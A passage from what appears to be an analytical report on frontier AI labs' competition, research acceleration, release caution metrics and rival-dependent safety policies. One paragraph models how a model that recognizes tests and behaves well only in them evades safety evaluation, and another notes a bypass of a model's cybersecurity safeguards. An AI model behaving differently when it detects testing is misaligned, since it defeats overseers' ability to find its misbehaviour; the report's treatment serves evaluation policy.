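Anthropic's public statements had also been less alarming than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

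### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's account from September 6 measures activity more than progress. By mid-August, its research organization was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by then.

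OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures, because people still choose the direction of research and compute limits how many ideas they can test. It did not estimate how much faster its models were improving, so its account can't be compared directly with METR's factor of two.

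Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026. A senior executive later credited AI with more of the lab's recent gains, so Google's position is less clear than OpenAI's.

### Can a hidden lead compound?

Liberty asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". If each unreleased model helps a lab build the next one before rivals can use the previous one, a public release no longer eliminates the lead. Sottiaux described Astra as OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and said the model had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. But Sottiaux was promoting the company's product, and a faster product schedule may not mean faster progress in AI.

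How long a lab keeps a model to itself matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Alder's newest model lets it work at twice the old pace, while Birch, with older tools, works at 1.5 times the old pace. Every three months, Alder builds a better model, which adds another 0.5 times the old pace to its speed, and releases the previous model to everyone, including Birch.

1. In a year, Alder makes as much progress as it would have made in 33 months at the old pace, and Birch makes 27 months' worth. Alder's lead has grown by six months of old-pace work.
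2. If Alder instead releases each model after one month, Birch spends only a third of its time with older tools. The lead grows by two months of old-pace work.
3. Birch has become faster too. After a year in the first case, it gets tools that let it work at 3.5 times the old pace, so it needs less than two months to make up those six.

A compounding lead can therefore grow a lot in capability while growing much less in the time a rival needs to catch up.

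Private tools may not compound a lead if rivals soon get the same ones. Labs sell their models, and Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. But customers get an older model than the one the lab uses itself. They also have to pay to use it, and Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points to large budgets for running AI as a second advantage of the leading labs. Rivals within the top three are closer to having the same tools, because they have unreleased models of their own. If private tools do compound a lead, labs outside the top three should fall behind first.

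The other reply is that experiments need compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double Anthropic's pace of progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. It has to speed up even more as the easy ideas run out, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, close to the figure of 12 in Anthropic's staff survey.

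By the same formula, limited compute for experiments slows research. Researchers who work ten times as fast with the same compute find better methods only about three times as fast, and those who work a hundred times as fast find them ten times as fast.

Labs can also buy more compute for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post, argues that a lab will want more compute as its researchers become more productive. By this reasoning, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's estimate of 80% to 44%, with compute accounting for the difference. The calculation assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. If it is roughly right, a rival with similar AI tools but fewer chips would fall behind, and one with more chips, such as Google, could catch up.

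METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration in the next twelve months. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed the limits on compute.

The public scores of late 2026 suggest that rivals were keeping up. If Anthropic alone had gone from 15 to 29 points a year, it would have gained about 13 points on its competitors between December 2025 and November 2026. On the ECI, it instead went from about 4 points behind first place to roughly level with OpenAI at the top. The two indices are not identical, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. Either OpenAI had also sped up, or Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than the AECI suggests. Google also recovered from 12 points behind to 3 in the autumn, while reporting no speed-up from AI.

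If release delays stay the same, faster research leaves more capability hidden inside labs, even if no lead compounds. A lab that waits 15 weeks to release a model ends the wait about 4 points ahead of its own public model if it improves by 15 points a year, and more than 8 points ahead if it improves by 29. To keep the hidden capability from growing, labs would have to release models sooner or let outsiders see more of their internal progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, letting outsiders see more would also make it easier for rivals to slow down together.

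## How can release caution be measured?

Release caution is what a lab does before and during a release to find and limit a model's dangers. No index tracks it the way the ECI tracks capability. Labs do most of this work in private, so outsiders depend on leaks, published documents and the labs' own answers to surveys. Few of these records start before 2025, and a lab can look good in most of them without being careful.

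### Days of safety testing

The best-known figures on testing time come from a Financial Times story of April 11, 2025. Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), reports that OpenAI cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the story cited eight people familiar with the matter and also described fewer resources and less thorough testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

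The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story a week later. A spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Those rules don't show how long the tests took.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the story, and the length of the model's testing depends on whose testing one counts. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so its own staff could have tested some version of it for about four months. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, that no outside group had access for longer than two to three weeks. METR had 15 days, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

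"Days" and "two to three weeks" can both be true, because the second figure is the longest access any group had. The six months for GPT-4 may not be comparable with either, since OpenAI used that figure for its whole safety effort before the launch. Testing time probably fell, given how many people described it, but comparing GPT-4's six months with the shortest recent test may exaggerate the drop.

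A short test can also be a better one. OpenAI can now automatically run GPT-5.5 through 15 simulated network attacks, 16 times each. Other tests still take time because they depend on people, who don't work faster when the software improves. In one trial for Claude 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model's help, and then had experts grade the plans.

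The same amount of testing also reveals less as models get better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, 300 test tasks have a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once. If it recognizes four tests in five and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 45%, and the lab needs 1,500 tasks to get back to 95%.

### Delayed and restricted releases

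The time between finishing a model and releasing it is known for only a few models. A long delay may reflect caution, but a lab may also hold back a finished model because it lacks the chips to serve millions of customers or because its lawyers are unsure about a new rule.

Governments can cause delays too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Counting those weeks as caution by Anthropic would be a mistake, because the government ordered the restriction.

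Restricted access has the same problem. At least four models in 2026 went to a limited group first, for different reasons. Anthropic and Google limited Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon to people defending software or computer systems. Meta limited Muse Wonder Full to subscribers to its programming product, which looks like a commercial decision. The US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

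A count of restricted releases would treat all four alike. It would also suggest that labs became more careful in 2026, although restricted releases increased partly because models became more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that some models in the first half of that year reached a level that companies themselves thought too risky for an unrestricted release.

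### Does the system card appear on release day?

This indicator is easy to check because both dates are public. Several labs did badly on it in spring 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as released without a model card (Google's name for a system card) and GPT-4.1 without a safety report. xAI announced Grok 3 in February, and the Future of Life Institute had still not found a relevant card for the model when it published its index in July.

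Google did publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by then. It considered the early release a "preview" and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. But people were already using the model, which had taken first place on the ECI on March 25. A lab can therefore postpone the date its documents are due by calling a release a preview.

GPT-4.1 is a weaker example of carelessness because it never led the ECI. If OpenAI had already tested a more capable model, a new report on GPT-4.1 might have added little. A fair comparison needs a rule for which models should have a card. Requiring one for every model that took first place is a rule that labs can't adjust to suit themselves.

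Documentation has improved since then. xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 that corrected an error in its earlier reporting, and Meta published a long safety report on Muse Spark. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of nine AI providers, found that six publish safety comparisons between successive model versions.

Recent disputes are about what counts as a new model. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests before the launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic concludes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own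 safety commitments* that users probably had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of its predecessor.

A card can also appear on time but describe a slightly different model from the one released. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the card. Anthropic reported no such changes to Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't check either answer. None of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* offers a public way to confirm that customers are using the model the lab tested, and some product names automatically switch to a newer model.

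### What the card covers

The length of a card is easy to measure but is weak evidence of caution. In its 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages of each lab's main document and the pages on frontier risks, such as help with weapons or hacking.

| Model | Total pages | Pages on frontier risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 122 | 36 | 30% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 51% |
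| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | 7% |

Anthropic comes first by number of pages and OpenAI by share. Twenty-nine of Anthropic's pages are an assessment of Claude's behavior, which the institute counted separately.

Safety reports also get longer when models could do more harm, because the lab has more to write about. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties, so it applied stricter safeguards and explained them in an additional 25-page report. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 had more than 200 pages.

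A checklist of reported tests is a more useful measure of caution than a page count. For Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the labs reported testing for dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and automated AI research. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported tests on weapons and hacking but none on AI research. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral Large 3.

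A company can complete the same checklist for each release while changing how thoroughly it tests. In controlled "uplift" trials, researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, which gives more direct evidence of danger than a written exam for the model. In mid-2025 Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to report such a trial for its latest model. It ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had already tested the stronger Mythos Preview by then, so it had less reason to run a new trial, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean it took less care.

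Some tests stop being informative as models improve. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the hacking challenges in one set, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models had reached the limit of nearly all tests of that type. A lab that repeats such a test can still list it as done, but learns almost nothing about how much more dangerous the next model is.

Bad results don't show that a lab was careless, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behavior found in testing is only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. A lab that tests more thoroughly will usually find worse behavior, so its model card will look more alarming than a rival's.

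The largest study of release documents, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), coded 186 reports that developers published with their models, checking for seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Developers said in interviews that they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or satisfied a rule. The study left out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so it can't show whether labs also reported less about those.

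### Access for outside testers

The Future of Life Institute asks labs to choose a range for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. The table combines three rounds of answers, including those in the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

| Model | Longest outside access |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 2–3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 version) | 3–5 weeks |
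| Grok 4 (July 2025) | More than 5 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2–3 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2–3 weeks |

OpenAI gave the same answer three times in a year, so its answers show no further fall after the Financial Times story. Google's answer dropped by one range. But the ranges are so wide that a lab could cut access from 21 days to 15 without changing its answer. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure for their 2026 models. AISI, the British government's institute, got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before its release.

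These answers are consistent with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reports that outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

xAI reported the longest access for its model, without naming the testers. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave the company a failing grade overall. Long access evidently doesn't guarantee careful testing, and what testers may do with a model matters as much as how long they have it. For all three of its models in the table, OpenAI gave at least some testers a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google switched off the relevant safety filters for both of its models but did not report going that far.

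Most testers can still only send the model questions through an online connection and cannot inspect the lab's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic in 2026 went further, but it wasn't tied to one release, so a count of testing days before release would leave it out.

The timing of tests matters too. OpenAI said outside testing of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished after the company was already using each model widely in-house. Such tests may protect customers, but they come too late to catch a danger to the lab itself.

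Counting testers can also mislead. OpenAI named nine outside organizations that tested GPT-5 and seven that tested GPT-5.5. METR, one of the two missing from the later list, had early access to GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, METR chose not to evaluate the model directly because it was short of staff and already working on a longer assessment with the company. OpenAI listed only METR and the US and British government institutes as having no financial ties to the company.

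Labs also control much of what the public learns from these tests. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it supports testers who want to publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI and Google each have the final say over what goes into their own system cards. A short summary in a card could therefore mean that the test was short, that its details were confidential or that its results were embarrassing.

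### Ratings by outside bodies

Two groups turn many of these facts into scores. The older set of scores is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above 37 in 2023. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the latest average as 40.

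Part of this apparent drop in openness comes from a different list of companies. The index added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 50. The researchers also made several requirements stricter, and only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Scores for individual companies avoid the first of these problems. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI's fell by 14 points, and Google's and Anthropic's by less than 10 each. These drops are signs of less disclosure, though the stricter requirements explain an unknown part of them.

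The index also lags behind model releases. The December 2025 edition scored o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), but all four had newer successors by then. The index is also broad, and many of its points concern training data and business practices. IBM, which is not a frontier lab, came first with 95.

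The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring release caution. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
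|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |

All three top labs scored slightly higher than a year before, whereas all three had lost points on the transparency index. These results don't contradict each other, because the two indices cover different dates and mostly different things. But they make it easy to find a rating to support a claim that the labs are improving or that they are getting worse.

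Small changes in the institute's scores mean little, because experts choose their own weights within each subject, the panel gained a member, and the 2026 edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents. OpenAI's score rose over the year, yet its letter grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026. xAI's drop is large enough to take seriously, but this was also the first time the company didn't answer the survey, so reviewers had less evidence in its favor. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it.

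Both indices rate companies at intervals of months, while labs release models every few weeks, so the indices can't show whether a lab took less care with a particular model because a rival was close.

### When the law requires disclosure

Publishing a system card was voluntary in most of the United States until 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1 of that year (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy these requirements, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

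California's AI safety law makes a card published on release day weaker evidence of caution. In 2025, a lab that published one on time had chosen to finish its paperwork before launching. In 2026, even a lab that cared only about beating its rivals would have a reason to do so, since each violation can cost up to $1 million (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). If late cards became rarer after January 2026, that wouldn't show that competition had stopped putting pressure on safety.

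California's AI safety law began to influence Anthropic before the law took effect. The company published its compliance plan on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the deadline, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

But the law may have changed little for labs that already published cards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that stricter state bills failed and that the ones that passed mostly follow existing industry practice. The law's effect should then be largest on labs that used to publish late or not at all. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments but doesn't set a minimum number of testing days, so differences above the legal minimum can still reflect caution.

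Later laws will complicate comparisons further. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. These reports should provide better evidence than surveys, but because the audits will be mandatory, outside scrutiny will be a weaker sign that a lab chose to be careful.

### Indicators that work across years

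Four indicators are specific enough to compare between releases and hard enough to manipulate:

1. **Delay of the safety document.** Count the days from first public access to the publication of dangerous-capability results, for every model that took first place on the ECI. A "preview" counts as public access if anyone can sign up. Results from before and after January 2026 need separate treatment because of SB 53.
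2. **Outside access before release.** Use the Future of Life Institute's ranges for the longest access, and note whether testers had a version without safeguards. This record starts in 2025 and has gaps for Anthropic and Meta.
3. **Tests completed.** Check whether the lab reported tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and misaligned behavior, and whether it released the version it had tested. Record uplift trials separately, since they are slow and a lab in a hurry might drop them first.
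4. **Safety-related restrictions.** Count the days between first outside access and general release, but only where the lab itself limited access because of a stated danger.

Total testing time would be the best of these measures if labs published it for every model, but the best-known figures still come from one news story in April 2025. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is useful when both the dates and the reason for the delay are known. Page counts and overall ratings are too easily affected by things other than caution.

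Comparing one lab's releases over time is safer than comparing labs with each other, because labs differ in what they disclose. Even then, the comparison can miss a decline in caution. If OpenAI gives outside testers two to three weeks with each new model while the models become much better at hacking, its caution has fallen relative to the danger even though testing time hasn't changed.

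## Do the labs' own safety rules depend on how close rivals are?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules depend on how close rivals are, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead or when its rivals are careful too. These clauses show that both labs expect competitors to affect their decisions, but not that competitors already have. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had no clear lead over OpenAI.

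### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

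The exception applies when another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

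OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards prevent less harm when a rival is careless, because criminals blocked in ChatGPT could get the same help from the rival's model.

The exception depends on how dangerous and how well protected a rival's model is, not on how close the rival is to first place. A lab far behind OpenAI can trigger it once that lab's model reaches the High threshold. Open-weight models are obvious candidates because users can remove their safeguards. If they stay three to seven months behind, OpenAI could meet the exception's first condition within months of reaching a threshold, so a lead would only delay the exception.

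The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the careless rival's can also be easy to meet. Suppose three labs have High models, with safeguards rated 80, 60 and 20 out of 100, and the two more careful labs both have OpenAI's exception in their rules. Each could cite the third lab and lower its safeguards to just above 20. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but each lab would measure the risk added by its own cut against a world that already has the third lab's model, so the added risk would look small. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception when OpenAI published it.

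Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the exception. The company's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it formally changes its requirements, not when rivals' models affect these judgments.

Rivals have less influence on whether a model counts as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model can't make OpenAI's count as less dangerous.

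OpenAI has since published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on its legal obligations. The new document says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic's original safety framework, from September 2023, had no exception of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

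Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two is wider for more dangerous capabilities. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide standard whatever others do. For models that could replace the world's leading specialists in designing new weapons, it promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security against well-resourced attackers.

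An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, a term tied to the automation of AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
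| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival is careless, or if it can't tell how careful the rival is. That may be the usual situation, since labs keep their strongest models private and the lead often changes within weeks. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

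Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the appendix sets no threshold in months or points. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in November shows how hard this is to judge, because it was equivalent to about four months of progress on the ECI but lasted eight days.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more care when its lead is wide. The promise to match careful competitors is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, in which firms hold back because their rivals do. But in that pattern a leader is most willing to wait when its rival is close, which is when Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies.

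These promises may already matter. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

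If the filing means that Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model soon, its promise to delay now depends on its competitors. OpenAI was level with it on the ECI by November 17, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would then have to delay only if it had strong evidence that all the relevant competitors were careful.

### Reasons and objections

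Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

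Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs near the frontier in more than one country stopped under the same conditions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a lead is also valuable because the leading company has the most influence on its competitors' safety practices. He thinks competitors adopt one of Anthropic's practices once they hear from job candidates or customers who chose Anthropic because of it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

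Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. If a lab can withdraw a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, employees and governments have less reason to rely on the next one.

Another problem is that any lab can use Anthropic's argument if it considers itself more careful than its rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic each think they are the more careful one, each can sincerely conclude that pausing alone would make the world less safe, so neither pauses.

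### Have these clauses changed what labs do?

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any change, so there should be a public record if it uses its exception. Anthropic's appendix has no similar requirement, so the company could decide that it no longer has a significant lead and continue without outsiders knowing that the clause had affected its decision.

Competition's clearest effect so far is on the labs' safety rules. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and gave its competitors as the reason. But it was acting in anticipation, since it says in the policy that the situation it fears, where a careful lab pauses and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

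The timing doesn't show that a narrow gap caused the change either. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic on public scores in February 2026, but Anthropic's staff received an early version of the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview on the same day the new policy took effect.

In November, Anthropic accepted several delays while OpenAI was close behind or level. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said the company had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, according to *Anthropic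 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Amodei said no safety incident had caused the pre-training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The frontier usually advances 14 ECI points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks, which is more than half the median lead at release in 2024 and 2025.

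The actual delay may be smaller, since researchers can improve their methods and data while they wait, and a lab's compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of compute it spends on research takes 22.1 months to reach its goal instead of 18.

These delays are evidence that a lab with a close rival will sometimes wait. They also suggest that the clauses are not reliable forecasts, because a lab can be more careful than it has promised to be. But most of what outsiders know about the delays comes from Amodei, who was using them to argue for legislation.

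### What would a 60-day wait cost?

Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a lab uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) took the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with their rivals.

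A sixty-day wait before a lab can use its new model for research is longer than the typical leading model had stayed on top, which was seven weeks as of July 2026. The wait would set a lab back less than this comparison suggests, because the lab can sell the new model in the meantime and continue its research with the previous one. Labs also tend to stay on top longer than their models do.

A rough calculation can estimate how much progress a lab loses by waiting to use its new models. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical labs, each finish a new model every three months. A lab works at twice the old pace with its newest model and at 1.5 times the old pace with the previous one. Birch uses each new model immediately, while Alder waits, so Alder makes three-quarters as much progress as Birch during the wait. If Birch gains 14 ECI points a year, Alder's losses are as follows.

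| Alder's wait | Progress lost per model | Progress lost per year | ECI points lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 14 days | 0.5 |
| 60 days | 15 days | 60 days | 2.3 |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 90 days | 3.5 |

A single wait reduces a lead only slightly, but a year of 60-day waits would use up most of a typical lead of just under 3 points, and a year of 90-day waits would use up all of it. A year of Anthropic's 14-day waits would use up about a sixth.

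Waiting would set a lab back further if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI automating its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. By those figures, if one of two equal labs adopted the 60-day wait and the other kept its pace, the waiting lab would end up about four months behind, which could be as much as a leading lab's whole lead.

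A lab that waits when its rivals don't may help them. If Alder releases a model 42 days after finishing it but doesn't use it for research until 60 days after finishing it, Birch can buy access and start using it for research 18 days before Alder does.

A rule that makes every lab wait delays them all, but no lab falls behind a competitor that kept going. Gan's model also suggests that a common rule reduces risk far more than one lab's restraint. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Amodei wants Congress to pass a binding law.

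Someone would have to check how labs use their unreleased models. Amodei's proposal includes evaluators working inside the companies, and Anthropic already has some from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson.

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. A 126-day delay would be about as long as some estimates of the gap between the leading models and the best open-weight ones, most of which are Chinese. If the developers of those open-weight models kept their current pace during the delay, American labs could lose much of their lead. But those developers might also slow down, because they rely partly on the leaders' methods and outputs. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

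Gould and Bostock mainly object that the wait is too short, even if it applies to all labs. They calculate that 60-day waits would gain about four months, but Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

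## Do labs release faster and less cautiously when leads are narrow?

Labs release far more often than they did when GPT-4 led, but narrow leads explain little of the change. There is even less evidence that narrow leads make labs less careful. The best evidence comes from spring 2025, and several events in 2026 count against this. OpenAI paused some of its training while it was level with Anthropic, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public after OpenAI had matched its general capability.

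### The two records side by side

Leads in this table are the new leader's margin over the best model any other lab had released by that day. Those up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the ECI, so some differ from the December 2025 scores given earlier. The release intervals for 2024 to mid-2026 come from *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), which counted 67 flagship releases by seven labs. The last two intervals are based on known release dates and may miss smaller models.

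| Period | Lead at release (ECI points) | Days between releases, OpenAI / Anthropic | Signs of caution or haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, Mar 2023–Feb 2024 | 16.5, down to 5.1 by August | No figure per lab | OpenAI spends six months on safety work before launch |
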